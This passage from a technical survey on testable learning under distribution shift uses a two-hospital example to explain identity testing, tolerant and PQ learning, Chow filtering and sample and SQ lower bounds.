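Computing time aside, B needs enough records to notice a harmful shift. Stavropoulos relates this number to a simpler problem from Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto (2026), in *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers*, published at the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC). An identity tester against a class $\mathcal C$ knows $D$ and receives records from $D'$. With high probability, it must accept if $D'=D$ and reject if

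$$\sup_{f\in\mathcal C}\big|\mathbb E_{D'}[f(x)]-\mathbb E_D[f(x)]\big|>\epsilon .$$

So the tester looks for a group that some classifier in the class can describe and that is noticeably more or less common at B than at A. In Bun and colleagues' example, the records come from patients with a certain disease, and the tester checks whether a small decision tree picks out a subgroup that is overrepresented among them.

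One way to run such a test is to mix equal numbers of records from A and B, label each record by hospital, and try to learn the label. If some classifier in the class classifies 60% of B's patients as positive but only 40% of A's, then guessing B for positives and A for negatives is correct for 60% of the records. Bun and colleagues use this idea to turn any testable agnostic learner into an identity tester.

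#### From one problem to the other

A TDS learner that meets the stricter definition also gives an identity tester, if the class contains the constant rules and the reverse of each classifier. We label all of A's records positive and run the learner on them and B's records. The tester rejects if the learner does. If the learner accepts, the classifier it returns must agree with the rule "everyone is positive" on all but a share $\epsilon$ of B's patients, since that rule has no training error. The training error of any other classifier $f$ in the class is the share of A's patients whom $f$ labels negative, so the returned classifier can disagree with $f$ on at most that share plus $\epsilon$ of B's patients. Together, these bounds imply that the share of patients whom $f$ labels negative is at most $2\epsilon$ higher in B than in A. The same argument for the reverse of $f$ shows that it is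 at most $2\epsilon$ lower.

In the opposite direction, an identity tester and an agnostic learner together give a TDS learner. A first trains a multiaccurate classifier $\hat f$. B must then check that no $f$ in the class disagrees with $\hat f$ much more often than at A, although an identity tester only checks the average of $f$ itself. Three checks are enough:

1. B runs the identity tester on its records.
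2. B keeps each record with half the probability that $\hat f$ labels it positive. It replaces each discarded record with one from $D$, drawn so that the mixture would again follow $D$ if $D'=D$, and runs the identity tester on the mixture.
3. B compares the share of patients whom $\hat f$ labels positive with the share at A.

The second and third checks limit how much $f$ can change on the patients whom $\hat f$ labels positive. Together with the first check, they also limit how much $f$ can change on the patients whom $\hat f$ labels negative.

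#### Rademacher complexity

The number of records for an identity tester depends on how well the class can fit random labels. Draw $m$ records from $D$ and give each a label $\sigma_i$ of $+1$ or $-1$ by tossing a fair coin. The Rademacher complexity is the average correlation that the best classifier achieves:

$$\mathcal R_m(\mathcal C,D)=\mathbb E\Big[\sup_{f\in\mathcal C}\Big|\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\sigma_i f(x_i)\Big|\Big].$$

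The complexity is 0.1 if the best classifier matches 55% of the random labels on average, and 1 if the class can fit any labels. Unlike the VC dimension, the complexity depends on $D$, so it can be small even for a rich class when most of A's patients are alike.

Bun and colleagues prove an upper and a lower bound:

- If $\mathcal R_m\le\epsilon/16$, then $m$ records plus a constant times $\log(1/\delta)/\epsilon^2$ are enough.
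- If $\mathcal R_m>4\epsilon$ and $m$ is at least a constant times $1/\epsilon^2$, every tester needs at least on the order of $\sqrt m$ records.

For the upper bound, the tester estimates the complexity from B's records and rejects if it is too high. Otherwise, the averages in B's sample are close to the true averages for every classifier in the class, and the tester can compare them directly with those at A.

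The lower bound uses a population of $m$ patients drawn from $D$, split randomly into two halves. If the class fits random labels on these patients, some classifier in the class usually has noticeably different averages on the two halves. A population of just one half therefore differs from $D$ in a way the tester must detect. But a sample of far fewer than $\sqrt m$ records from that half probably contains no patient twice, so it looks like a sample from $D$.

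Stavropoulos obtains the same characterization for TDS learning under the stricter definition, with extra factors polynomial in $1/\epsilon$ in the upper bound. Ignoring those factors, if the upper bound is a million records, the lower bound is only about a thousand. The lower bound holds even if A's labels have no noise, because the reduction above labels everyone positive.

Rademacher complexity alone can't close this gap for identity testing, because different classes lie near different ends of it. For example, testing unions of $k$ intervals on a line takes on the order of $\sqrt k$ records, while learning them takes on the order of $k$. This example doesn't settle the question for TDS learning, because a TDS learner must learn the class as well as test B's records.

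## What to do when the test rejects

When a learner rejects, hospital B has no certified classifier but still has to decide whether to use A's model. The rejection alone is weak evidence against the model, because completeness only requires the learner to accept when $D'=D$. Suppose A offers its model to 100 hospitals. At 20, the patients are just like A's, at 60 they differ in ways that don't reduce the model's accuracy, and at the other 20 they differ in ways that do. A learner may reject at all 80 hospitals whose patients differ, although the model would have done well at 60 of them.

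B can learn more from which check failed. If the average square of one coordinate is 100 times too large, B should look for typing errors or a different unit of measurement. If too many patients lie close to the model's boundary, the problem is more serious, because A's data don't determine those patients' labels. B may correct its records and run the learner again, but the second run counts towards the total failure probability. If B deletes records instead of correcting them, the new certificate doesn't cover patients with records like the deleted ones.

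If the records are in order, B can label some of its own data, use a test that tolerates small shifts, or let the model abstain on some patients.

### Labelling some of B's patients

Stavropoulos mentions a line of work in which the learner also has labelled data from the new population. Even a few labels help to check a single finished model. If the model classifies all 90 randomly chosen patients at B correctly, B can be 99% confident that its error there is below 5%, because a model with an error of 5% or more would get all 90 right less than 1% of the time. If B checks 20 candidate models on the same patients and keeps one that makes no mistakes, it needs 149 patients for the same confidence.

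This check works for any $\lambda$ and any shift, so it can replace the unlabelled test. But getting labels takes time and money. To label readmission within a month, B has to wait a month for each patient's outcome, and to label a diagnosis it may need a specialist's opinion.

### Tests that tolerate small shifts

A tolerant TDS learner must accept, with probability at least $1-\delta$, whenever the total variation distance between $D$ and $D'$ is at most a chosen number $\theta$. Goel and colleagues gave the first efficient learners of this kind. When their general learner accepts, the test error is at most

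$$O(\lambda)+2\theta+\epsilon .$$

With $\lambda=0$, $\theta=0.02$ and $\epsilon=0.05$, the bound is 9%. Any $\theta$ is allowed, but the bound is only useful if $\theta$ is small, roughly the same order as $\epsilon$.

| Class | Training marginal | Run-time of the tolerant learner |
|---|---|---|
| Halfspaces, realizable setting | Gaussian | $d^{O(\log 1/\epsilon)}$ |
| Halfspaces | Gaussian or uniform on the hypercube | $d^{\tilde O(1/\epsilon^2)}$ |
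| Intersections of $n$ halfspaces | Gaussian or uniform on the hypercube | $d^{\tilde O(n^6/\epsilon^2)}$ |
| Decision trees of size $s$ | Uniform on the hypercube | $d^{O(\log(s/\epsilon))}$ |
| Formulas of size $s$ and depth $t$ | Uniform on the hypercube | $d^{O(\sqrt s\,(\log(s/\epsilon))^{5t/2})}$ |

These run-times have the same form as those of the first TDS learners, so tolerance leads to at most a larger constant or logarithmic factor in the exponent.

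#### Removing outliers

The moment test rejects if an average at B is either too high or too low. But its proof only needs the average squared difference between two polynomials not to be much larger at B than at A. Goel and colleagues therefore remove some of B's records until this one-sided condition holds. They describe the removal by a selector $g$, with $g(x)=1$ for records to keep and $g(x)=0$ for the others. For every polynomial $p$ of degree at most $k$, the selector satisfies

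$$\mathbb E_{D'}\big[p(x)^2g(x)\big]\le\frac{200}{\alpha}\,\mathbb E_D\big[p(x)^2\big],$$

where $\alpha$ is a parameter between 0 and 1. After discarding a few records with enormous values, the algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Among all polynomials whose average square at A is at most 1, it finds the one with the largest average square over B's remaining records.
2. If this average is below about $50/\alpha$, it stops.
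3. Otherwise, it finds the smallest threshold $\tau$ for which records with $p(x)^2>\tau$ are at least $10/\alpha$ times as common at B as at A, and removes those records.

In the earlier example, one record in 10,000 has a mistyped entry of 1,000, so the average square of the affected coordinate is about 101. With $k=1$ and $\alpha=0.8$, this is above the limit of 62.5, and the algorithm looks for a threshold beyond which records are 12.5 times as common at B as at A. If we ignore sampling error, the threshold is an absolute value of about 4.5. Removing every record beyond it eliminates all the typing errors and only about 9 in a million correct records. The average square falls back to about 1, and the algorithm stops.

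The algorithm can't remove much of A's population, because each group it removes is far more common at B. If the removed groups contain a share $q$ of A's patients, they contain at least $10q/\alpha$ of B's. The difference between these shares is at most the total variation distance, so $q$ is at most $\alpha/9$ times that distance. With sampling error, the theorem bounds the removed share by $\alpha\,d_{TV}(D,D')+\epsilon/2$ at A, and therefore by $(1+\alpha)\,d_{TV}(D,D')+\epsilon/2$ at B. A learner can accept if it has removed no more than this and count every removed record as an error, which accounts for the $2\theta$ in the bound.

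The learner also accepts some populations that are far from A's. Goel and colleagues show that it accepts with high probability if no group of patients is more than twice as common at B as at A. Suppose A's patients are Gaussian and B treats only the half with above-average risk scores. The total variation distance between the two populations is 0.5, but any classifier's error at B is at most twice its error at A if the labelling rule is the same.

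A tolerant TDS learner may accept a distant population as long as its classifier works there, so it doesn't need to measure total variation distance. Goel and colleagues note that, for continuous records, every existing algorithm for testing whether two distributions are close in total variation distance, with tolerance for small differences, takes time exponential in $d$. A universal learner must instead accept every population in a broad family, however far it is from A's.

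### Abstaining patient by patient

In the earlier two-rule example, no learner could certify a classifier for all of B's patients, because A's data didn't determine the labels of the half who were over 80. But the model is reliable for everyone else, so B could use it for them while doctors decide about the patients over 80.

PQ learning, which Goldwasser and colleagues introduced, formalizes this. The learner receives the same data as a TDS learner, but it never rejects the whole population. It returns a classifier $\hat f$ and a selector $g$, and predicts only for patients with $g(x)=1$. In the realizable setting, two guarantees must hold together with probability at least $1-\delta$:

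- *Accuracy.* At most a share $\epsilon$ of B's patients receive a wrong prediction.
- *Rejection rate.* The selector abstains on at most a share $\epsilon$ of A's patients.

The rejection rate is for patients at A, because abstention at B has no upper limit unless the shift is limited too. At B, the selector abstains on at most a fraction $d_{TV}(D,D')+\epsilon$ of patients, which is 50% plus $\epsilon$ in the two-rule example.

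The accuracy guarantee counts errors as a share of all B's patients. If $\epsilon=0.05$ and the selector abstains on 90% of them, half of the remaining predictions may be wrong. To bound the error rate among the predictions it receives, B should divide $\epsilon$ by the share of patients who receive one.

B can combine abstention with labelling. If it follows up 230 randomly chosen patients over 80, it can be 99% confident that the model's error in that group is at most 10 percentage points above its error in the sample. The group makes up half of B's population, so this margin adds 5 points to the bound on the overall error. Abstention can also be unfair. Goel and colleagues warn of this when whole populations that overlap with minority groups are rejected, and a selector that leaves out most patients over 80 raises the same concern.

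#### Checking the selector

A can check the rejection rate on its own records. In an appendix, Goldwasser and colleagues bound the probability that a fixed selector abstains on none of $n$ records from A but on at least $\epsilon n$ of another $n$. Suppose we pool the $2n$ records and split them at random. For this event to occur, the selector must abstain on at least $\epsilon n$ records, and all of them must land in the second half. Each does so with probability at most 1/2, given that the previous ones did, so the probability of the event is at most $2^{-\epsilon n}$. For $n=1{,}000$ and $\epsilon=0.02$, this is about one in a million, so A can choose among 10,000 selectors, fixed in advance, with a total failure probability below 1%.

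The hard part is finding a good selector. Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm works for any training distribution, but even when A's records are Gaussian, it needs an oracle for empirical risk minimization, a subroutine that finds the classifier in the class with the fewest errors on any given labelled sample. That task is NP-hard even for very simple classes.

#### Reliable learning

Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, showed that an easier task, reliable agnostic learning, is enough for PQ learning. This task involves no distribution shift, and the two are computationally equivalent when the training distribution may be arbitrary.

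A positively reliable learner must produce almost no false positives. It may also miss only slightly more positive patients than the class's best classifier with no false positives. The class must contain the rule "everyone is negative", so that at least one such classifier exists. A negatively reliable learner must meet the same requirements with the labels swapped. A fully reliable learner can combine the two by predicting a label only where the corresponding learner predicts it, and abstaining elsewhere.

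Reliable learning is at least as hard as learning from error-free labels and no harder than agnostic learning. Parities seem hard to learn agnostically but have an efficient reliable learner.

#### Faster algorithms for known training marginals

If A's records follow a known distribution, PQ learning can be much faster. For homogeneous halfspaces under the Gaussian in the realizable setting, the selector can abstain on the disagreement region from the boundary test. Goel and colleagues note that this requires no records from B, so A could supply the model and selector together. With 100 measurements and a direction known to within 0.01 radians, the selector would abstain on about 8% of A's patients.

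For other classes, Goel and colleagues use the selector from outlier removal. It may abstain on a share $\eta$ of A's patients, and the sandwiching polynomials must be accurate to about $\epsilon\eta$ instead of $\epsilon$. With $\eta=\epsilon$, the run-time exponent for halfspaces rises from $\tilde O(1/\epsilon^2)$ to $\tilde O(1/\epsilon^4)$. For decision trees, the run-time has the same form as before because the degree is logarithmic. In the realizable setting, these results also hold against an adversary who takes a sample of A's records and replaces any number of them. The learner may then abstain on only a few of the records that the adversary left unchanged.

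Noisy labels make PQ learning harder. Goel and colleagues guarantee that at most a share $O(\lambda/\eta)+\epsilon$ of B's patients receive wrong predictions. Suppose labelling errors in A make the model differ from the rule $f^*$ on 1% of A's patients, all in a group that makes up 10% of A. If B treats only this group and its labels follow $f^*$, the model is wrong for 10% of B's patients. A selector that can't tell which members of the group are affected must either accept this error or abstain on the whole group, which is 10% of A's patients. The error in the first case and the rejection rate in the second are both $\sqrt{0.01}$. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that for some simple classes, one of the two has to be of order $\sqrt\lambda$.

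### Why PQ learning gives TDS learning

B can turn a PQ learner into a tolerant TDS learner by counting abstentions. It runs the selector on fresh records, rejects if the share of abstentions is too high, and otherwise uses the classifier for everyone. If the PQ learner has error $\gamma$ and rejection rate $\eta$, Goel and colleagues show that the new learner has tolerance $\theta$ and error at most

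$$\gamma+\eta+\theta+\epsilon .$$

If $D'$ is within $\theta$ of $D$, the selector abstains on a share of at most $\eta+\theta$ of B's patients. B can therefore estimate this share to within $\epsilon/2$ and set the limit at $\eta+\theta+\epsilon/2$. If the learner accepts, the true share is at most $\eta+\theta+\epsilon$. Even if the classifier is wrong about all of these patients, they add at most $\eta+\theta+\epsilon$ to the error $\gamma$ on the others. With $\gamma=\eta=0.02$, $\theta=0.03$ and $\epsilon=0.02$, the total error is at most 9%, and B needs about 26,500 fresh records to estimate the share with 99% confidence.

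With noisy labels, this conversion also carries over the $\sqrt\lambda$ limit of PQ learning. Goel and colleagues therefore apply outlier removal directly in their tolerant learner, which keeps the dependence on $\lambda$ linear.

### From rejecting a population to rejecting patients

Building a PQ learner from a TDS learner is harder, because a TDS learner that rejects B's population gives no information about individual patients. In 2026, Klivans and colleagues proved that TDS and PQ learning are nevertheless equivalent in the realizable setting when the learner has to work for every training distribution. Their PQ learner runs the TDS learner many times and uses its rejections to tell A's patients from B's.

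#### A distinguisher for one patient

Suppose the TDS learner takes $m$ unlabelled records. It accepts 99% of the time if they all come from A and 9% of the time if they all come from B. We can replace A's records with B's one at a time. Let $q_j$ be the probability of acceptance when the first $j$ records come from B and the rest from A. Then

$$q_0-q_m=(q_0-q_1)+(q_1-q_2)+\dots+(q_{m-1}-q_m).$$

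The left-hand side is 0.9, so at least one of the $m$ differences is $0.9/m$ or more. This is called a hybrid argument. Suppose one such difference is at position $j$. To classify a new patient, we put the patient's record at position $j$, with $j-1$ records from B before it and $m-j$ from A after it, and run the learner. If it accepts, we guess that the patient comes from A, and otherwise from B. With $m=1{,}000$, the probability that we guess A is at least 0.0009 higher for a patient from A than for one from B.

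In the general proof, the TDS learner fails with probability 0.01 and rejects B's population at least 2% of the time. This is enough for a distinguisher with an advantage of order $1/m$. The algorithm finds suitable positions and surrounding records by trying many and measuring each one's advantage on fresh data.

#### Why ordinary boosting fails

Boosting combines many weak classifiers into a strong one. AdaBoost, the best-known method, gives more weight to records that the previous classifiers got wrong, then trains another classifier on the reweighted data. Here, the TDS learner might accept the reweighted populations and so produce no new distinguisher. The classifier it returned would have low error on the reweighted version of B, but its error on B's real population could be large.

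Klivans and colleagues therefore adapt martingale boosting, which splits the records into regions without reweighting them inside a region. If a classifier is accurate on B's patients within each region, the total error is just the sum of the errors from the regions. The method uses a branching program, a flowchart in which different paths can meet again. Each patient starts at the top, and a distinguisher at each node votes for A or B. The next node depends only on how many votes there have been and how many were for A. The algorithm also randomizes some votes so that, on an equal mixture of the two populations, both votes are about equally common.

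A path ends in one of three kinds of region:

- *The learner accepts.* On the patients from A and B who reach this region, the TDS learner accepts with high probability. The selector allows predictions, and the classifier is a majority vote over accepting runs.
- *Almost only B's patients.* The selector abstains, which affects few of A's patients.
- *Almost only A's patients.* The classifier can predict anything, because errors here affect few of B's patients.

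If the learner keeps rejecting, the votes eventually separate the two populations. Each vote has an advantage of only about $1/m$, so this takes on the order of $m^2\log(1/\epsilon)$ votes.

#### An example with three regions

Suppose that $\epsilon=0.05$ and the program has divided the patients by age.

| Region | Share of A | Share of B | Decision | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 80 | 58% | 50% | Use the learner's classifier | Errors on at most 2.5% of B's patients |
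| Over 80 | 2% | 48% | Abstain | Abstention on 2% of A's patients |
| Under 18 | 40% | 2% | Predict $+1$ for everyone | Errors on at most 2% of B's patients |

The first row assumes an error of at most 5% within the region. The selector abstains on 2% of A's patients, and the classifier is wrong for at most 4.5% of B's. If the classifier comes from the majority vote, whose error bound is four times as large, the total rises to 12%. B can reduce the total by running the whole procedure with a smaller $\epsilon$. Half of B's patients can now receive useful predictions, whereas the original TDS learner would have given B none.

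#### What the equivalence covers

The TDS learner has to work on A's patients within each region, not just on A's whole population. Even if A's records are Gaussian, the records in one region generally are not, so a learner designed for Gaussian data loses its guarantee there. Klivans and colleagues note that the argument still works for properties that each individual record has, such as a minimum distance from the true boundary. Hardness results for PQ learning also carry over to distribution-free TDS learning.

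The construction runs in polynomial time, but no hospital could use it as stated. With $m=1{,}000$, $\epsilon=0.1$ and all constants set to 1, the program has about 2.3 million levels and more than a trillion nodes. A single patient's record may pass through millions of nodes, and the TDS learner runs at each one. The selector is also randomized, so it may handle patients with identical records differently.

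### Iterative Chow filtering

For known training marginals, outlier removal is far more direct, but it requires $L_2$-sandwiching. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) showed that the weaker $L_1$ condition is enough for PQ learning. Like the Chow test, its filter uses both the trained classifier $\hat f$ and B's records.

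A selector can't always make the Chow parameters at B equal to those at A. Suppose A's patients are spread evenly over $[-1,1]$ and B's over $[0,1]$, and $\hat f$ labels everyone from 0 upwards positive. A selector that abstains on few of A's patients must keep nearly all of B's. The classifier then labels all of B's remaining patients positive, compared with half of A's.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues therefore only require that certain averages are at most $R$ times as large at B, where $R>1$ is a chosen factor. With labels 0 and 1 instead of $-1$ and $+1$, and for nonnegative polynomials $p$ of low degree, the conditions are

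$$\mathbb E_{D'}[\hat f p\,g]\lesssim R\,\mathbb E_D[\hat f p],\qquad \mathbb E_{D'}[(1-\hat f)p\,g]\lesssim R\,\mathbb E_D[(1-\hat f)p],$$

where $\lesssim$ allows a small additional error. In the example, $R=2$ is enough without any abstention.

#### Why the condition limits the error

The classifier and the true rule $f^*$ disagree either because $\hat f=1$ and $f^*=0$, or because $\hat f=0$ and $f^*=1$. Sandwiching polynomials bound both cases:

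$$\hat f(1-f^*)\le\hat f(1-p_{\text{down}}),\qquad (1-\hat f)f^*\le(1-\hat f)p_{\text{up}} .$$

The polynomials $1-p_{\text{down}}$ and $p_{\text{up}}$ are never negative, so the filter's conditions apply to the right-hand sides. At A, each right-hand side exceeds its left-hand side by at most $\mathbb E_D[p_{\text{up}}-p_{\text{down}}]$ on average. The disagreement among B's selected patients is therefore at most about $R$ times the disagreement at A, and no step involves the square of a polynomial.

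#### The algorithm

A first trains $\hat f$ by fitting a polynomial with the smallest average absolute error. B, which also needs a sample of A's unlabelled records, then proceeds as follows:

1. It abstains on records where some polynomial that is small on average at A takes an extreme value.
2. It searches for a polynomial $p$ for which $\hat f|p|$ is small on average at A but $\hat fp$ is as large as possible on average over B's remaining records. It does the same with $1-\hat f$ in place of $\hat f$.
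3. If the largest average is at most $\epsilon$, it stops.
4. Otherwise, it finds a threshold above which $\hat f|p|$, or $(1-\hat f)|p|$, is more than $R$ times as common at B as at A. It abstains on all records above the threshold and returns to step 2.

Such a threshold exists because the average of a nonnegative quantity equals the area under the curve that plots the share of records above each threshold. If the average at B is more than $R$ times the average at A, then at some threshold the share at B must be more than $R$ times the share at A. The search in step 2 is a convex optimization problem, which standard methods solve in polynomial time.

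Each group that the filter removes is at least $R$ times as common at B as at A. The removed groups can't add up to more than B's whole population, so the selector abstains on at most about $1/R$ of A's patients. Each round also removes a minimum share of B's sample, which bounds the number of rounds. With 100 measurements, degree 2, $R=10$, $\epsilon=0.1$ and polynomials whose average square is at most 1, the bound is about 5.7 million rounds.

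#### The guarantee and its price

Let $\lambda_{\text{train}}$ and $\lambda_{\text{test}}$ be the training and test errors of $f^*$, which add up to $\lambda$. Setting $R=1/\eta$ gives a rejection rate of at most $\eta$ at A, and wrong predictions for at most a share

$$\lambda_{\text{test}}+\frac{\lambda_{\text{train}}+\mathrm{opt}}{\eta}+\epsilon$$

of B's patients. Earlier work had $O(\lambda/\eta)+\epsilon$, with an unspecified constant and with the errors at B also divided by $\eta$. If $f^*$ is wrong for 2% of B's patients and 0.5% of A's, no classifier does better at A, and $\eta=0.1$, the new bound is $0.12+\epsilon$.

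The factor $R$ makes the filter more tolerant than the Chow test but weakens its error bound. In the earlier example with three findings, the Chow test rejects B's population. With $R=2$, the filter removes nobody, because no group is more than twice as common at B as at A. But it guarantees only that disagreement with the true rule at most doubles from A to B. If the true label is the first finding, the majority rule is wrong for 25% of patients at both hospitals, and the bound at B is 50%.

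#### What becomes faster

The table compares run-times for PQ learning at constant error and rejection rate. The largest gains are for classes whose known $L_1$-sandwiching polynomials have a much lower degree than their $L_2$ ones. A DNF formula is an OR of ANDs, such as "fever and cough, or a positive swab".

| Class | Training marginal | Earlier run-time | Iterative Chow filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
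| DNF formulas of size $s$ | Uniform on the hypercube | $d^{\tilde O(\sqrt s)}$ | $d^{O(\log^2 s)}$ |
| Circuits of size $s$ and depth $t$ | Uniform on the hypercube | $d^{\sqrt s\,(\log s)^{O(t)}}$, formulas only | $d^{(\log s)^{O(t)}}$ |
| Degree-2 threshold functions | Uniform on the hypercube | $2^{O(d)}$ | $\mathrm{poly}(d)$ |
| Threshold functions of constant degree | Gaussian | $2^{\mathrm{poly}(d)}$ | $\mathrm{poly}(d)$ |
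| Functions of a constant number of halfspaces | Isotropic log-concave | None | $\mathrm{poly}(d)$ |

For DNF formulas, the improvement matters mainly when the formulas are very large. With natural logarithms and all constants set to 1, the exponent falls from 100 to 85 at $s=10{,}000$ and from 1,000 to 191 at $s=1{,}000{,}000$. The polynomial run-times can also be enormous. For degree-2 threshold functions on the hypercube, the known degree bound is $\tilde O(1/\epsilon^9)$, and PQ learning replaces $\epsilon$ with $\epsilon\eta/8$, which gives a degree of about $10^{26}$ at $\epsilon=\eta=0.1$.

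The new method does not require a bound on the polynomials' coefficients. This makes the last row of the table possible, because no such bound is known for the available polynomials under log-concave distributions. The filter also yields tolerant TDS learners for every class in the table. If $D$ and $D'$ are close, the filter abstains on at most a fraction $(d_{TV}(D,D')+\epsilon)/(R-1)$ of A's patients, so B can again count abstentions and accept if there are few.

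Chandrasekaran and colleagues leave open whether efficient PQ learning requires sandwiching polynomials. They also note that some TDS learners for special classes still have no PQ version, or even a tolerant one.

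## When no efficient test exists

For some combinations of concept class and training marginal, hospital B has no usable test, and its analysts can often recognise this before they collect any data. For monotone functions of many yes-or-no entries, B would need an unrealistic number of records, however fast its computers are. For some halfspaces and intersections of halfspaces, a moderate number of records contains enough information, but SQ algorithms take too long to extract it. If A's records may follow any distribution, a fast test even for halfspaces would solve problems that have been open in learning theory for decades. All three barriers exist even in the realizable setting, where labels are error-free.

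### Too few records

In their first paper on TDS learning, Klivans and colleagues prove a lower bound for monotone functions when $D$ is uniform on the hypercube. If $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ are at most 0.1 and $d$ is large enough, every TDS learner needs at least $2^{0.04d}$ training records or at least that many test records. Ordinary agnostic learning takes only $2^{\tilde O(\sqrt d)}$ for fixed $\epsilon$.

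Because the rule is monotone, a positive patient at A determines the label of a patient at B only if B's patient has every risk factor that A's patient has. For two random records with $d$ entries each, the chance of this is $(3/4)^d$, because each entry rules it out in one of four equally likely combinations. With 100 entries, the chance is about 3 in 10 trillion, so A's labels reveal almost nothing about any particular patient at B.

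The proof turns this into a contradiction:

1. Draw a list $S$ of $M$ random records. Let $f_S$ be the rule that a patient is positive if they have every risk factor of at least one record on the list. This rule is monotone.
2. Consider two situations. In the unshifted one, B's patients follow $D$ and everyone at both hospitals is negative. In the shifted one, B's patients come from the list and $f_S$ is the true rule, so all of them are positive.
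3. In the unshifted situation, a TDS learner must accept and label most of B's patients negative. In the shifted one, it must reject or label most of them positive. We can therefore tell the situations apart by running the learner and applying its classifier to fresh records from B.
4. Suppose the learner gets $N$ records from each hospital. B's records look like a sample from $D$ unless one item on the list appears twice, which has probability at most $N^2/M$.
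5. A's labels are all negative in both situations unless one of A's patients has every risk factor of a record on the list. This has probability at most $NM(3/4)^d$.
6. With $N=2^{0.04d}$ and $M=2^{0.1d}$, the two probabilities are about $2^{-0.02d}$ and $2^{-0.275d}$. For large $d$, the learner's data are almost always the same in both situations, so it can't behave as step 3 requires.

This argument does not apply to ordinary learning, because "everyone is negative" is a nearly perfect rule for A's patients in both situations. The rule fails only for a population concentrated on the few records where $f_S$ is positive.

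#### The bound at 100 and 1,000 entries

With $d=1{,}000$, the bound is $2^{40}$, or about a trillion records. The probability in step 4 is then about one in a million, and the probability in step 5 is far smaller, so the proof rules out learners that use fewer than $2^{40}$ records from each hospital.

With $d=100$, the bound is only 16 records. The published proof doesn't establish even that, because step 3 draws 10,000 fresh records from a list of 1,024. But we can adjust the argument to use one fresh record and a list of 100 million. A valid learner would then have to accept and label the fresh record negative with probability at least 0.72 in the unshifted situation and at most 0.2 in the shifted one, a gap of at least 0.52. At $d=100$, 7,000 records from each hospital are therefore not enough, because the data differ between the two situations with probability at most 0.47.

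This doesn't rule out a learner that uses a million records. About $2^{d/2}$ records from B, or $10^{15}$, would be enough to test directly whether $D'$ is uniform, and the true requirement may be anywhere in between. The comparison with ordinary learning also holds only for large $d$. With all constants set to 1 and $\epsilon$ ignored, $2^{0.04d}$ exceeds $2^{\sqrt d}$ only when $d$ is above 625.

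#### Checking a monotone rule in practice

The theorem assumes that each risk factor is present in half of all patients. If 100 independent risk factors each occur in 5% of patients, one patient has all of another's risk factors with probability 0.8%, and the argument fails. The argument also fails for records with only 10 yes-or-no entries, because A can learn the label of each of the 1,024 possible records.

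B can count the patients whose labels follow from A's labels and monotonicity. A patient at B must be positive if some positive patient at A has a subset of their risk factors, and negative if some negative patient at A has all of their risk factors and possibly more. If these rules determine the labels of all but a small share of B's population, B has a sound certificate in the realizable setting. The check isn't complete, because with 100 balanced entries it would reject even a population identical to A's.

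#### Convex sets

Klivans and colleagues prove the same bound of $2^{0.04d}$ for convex sets under the Gaussian. The proof replaces "everyone is negative" with a ball around the origin that contains fewer than 1% of A's patients. The shifted rule is the smallest convex set that contains this ball and the records on the list. In high dimensions, each listed record adds a narrow spike to the ball, and A's records almost never fall inside a spike.

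This works only if the records are far enough apart. At $d=100$, the proof needs distances of about 20, but two Gaussian records are typically only 14 apart. The probability estimate in the published proof becomes useful only when $d$ is at least several hundred thousand, so the theorem is a reason for caution about high-dimensional convex sets, not a usable bound for hospital data. If the set depends on only a few directions, the boundary tests described earlier avoid this barrier.

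### Too much computation for SQ algorithms

In their paper on intersections, Klivans and colleagues give the first SQ lower bounds for TDS learning that don't follow from those for ordinary learning. The table lists the time that SQ algorithms need to learn a fixed number $k$ of halfspaces in the realizable setting with a Gaussian training marginal. "Balanced" means that each label occurs in at least a fraction $\epsilon$ of A's patients.

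| Classifier | A's labels | Time for SQ algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| One homogeneous halfspace | Any | Polynomial in $d$ and $1/\epsilon$ |
| One general halfspace | Balanced | Polynomial in $d$ and $1/\epsilon$ |
| One general halfspace | Any | $d^{\tilde\Theta(\log 1/\epsilon)}$ |
| Intersection of $k\ge2$ homogeneous halfspaces | Balanced | Polynomial in $d$ and $1/\epsilon$ |
| Intersection of $k\ge2$ homogeneous halfspaces | Any | $d$ to a power that grows without limit as $\epsilon$ shrinks |
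| Intersection of $k\ge2$ general halfspaces | Balanced | $d^{\tilde\Theta(\log 1/\epsilon)}$ |

Testing can be slow when A's data may not reveal part of the boundary. If a single halfspace is far from the origin, all of A's labels may be negative. Balance prevents this for one halfspace but not for two, because one can produce both labels while the boundary of the other goes undetected. With two homogeneous halfspaces, A may have no positive patients at all. If their weight vectors are $v$ and $-v$, a patient is positive only when $v\cdot x=0$, which has probability zero under the Gaussian but may hold for many of B's patients.

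#### A hidden direction

Suppose that all of A's labels are negative and that the true rule may be "positive if $v\cdot x\ge\tau$" for some unknown direction $v$. Before a TDS learner certifies "everyone is negative", it must check that few of B's patients lie beyond $\tau$ in any direction. Klivans and colleagues construct populations for which this is hard to check. These populations are exactly Gaussian in every direction perpendicular to $v$, and along $v$ they match many Gaussian moments but have too many patients far from the origin. Distinguishing such a population from a Gaussian one is the problem of non-Gaussian component analysis.

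A small example shows how moments can miss the problem. Let the score $v\cdot x$ take only three values at B: 4 for 0.8% of patients, 0.70 for 61.7%, and −1.24 for 37.5%. Up to rounding, its first four moments are 0, 1, 0 and 3, the same as those of a standard normal variable. If everyone with a score of 4 or more is positive, 0.8% of B's patients are positive, compared with 0.003% of A's. B would notice the three values immediately if it knew $v$, but without $v$ it would find no difference in any moment up to degree 4. Extending the test to degree 5 would mean checking about 97 million monomials in 100 coordinates.

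In general, if the population matches the Gaussian's moments up to degree $m$, SQ algorithms need time of about $d^{\Omega(m)}$ to detect the hidden direction $v$. This is because $v$ could be any of a huge number of nearly perpendicular directions, and a single average differs noticeably from its Gaussian value for very few of them.

Distant patients limit how large $m$ can be because they have a large effect on high moments. A share $\epsilon$ of patients at distance $\tau$ adds $\epsilon\tau^m$ to the $m$-th moment, which is roughly $m^{m/2}$ under the Gaussian for even $m$. So $m$ can be as large as $\log(1/\epsilon)$, up to smaller factors. The learner for general halfspaces checks moments up to degree $O(\log 1/\epsilon)$ for the same reason, so the upper and lower bounds nearly agree.

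#### When the bounds apply

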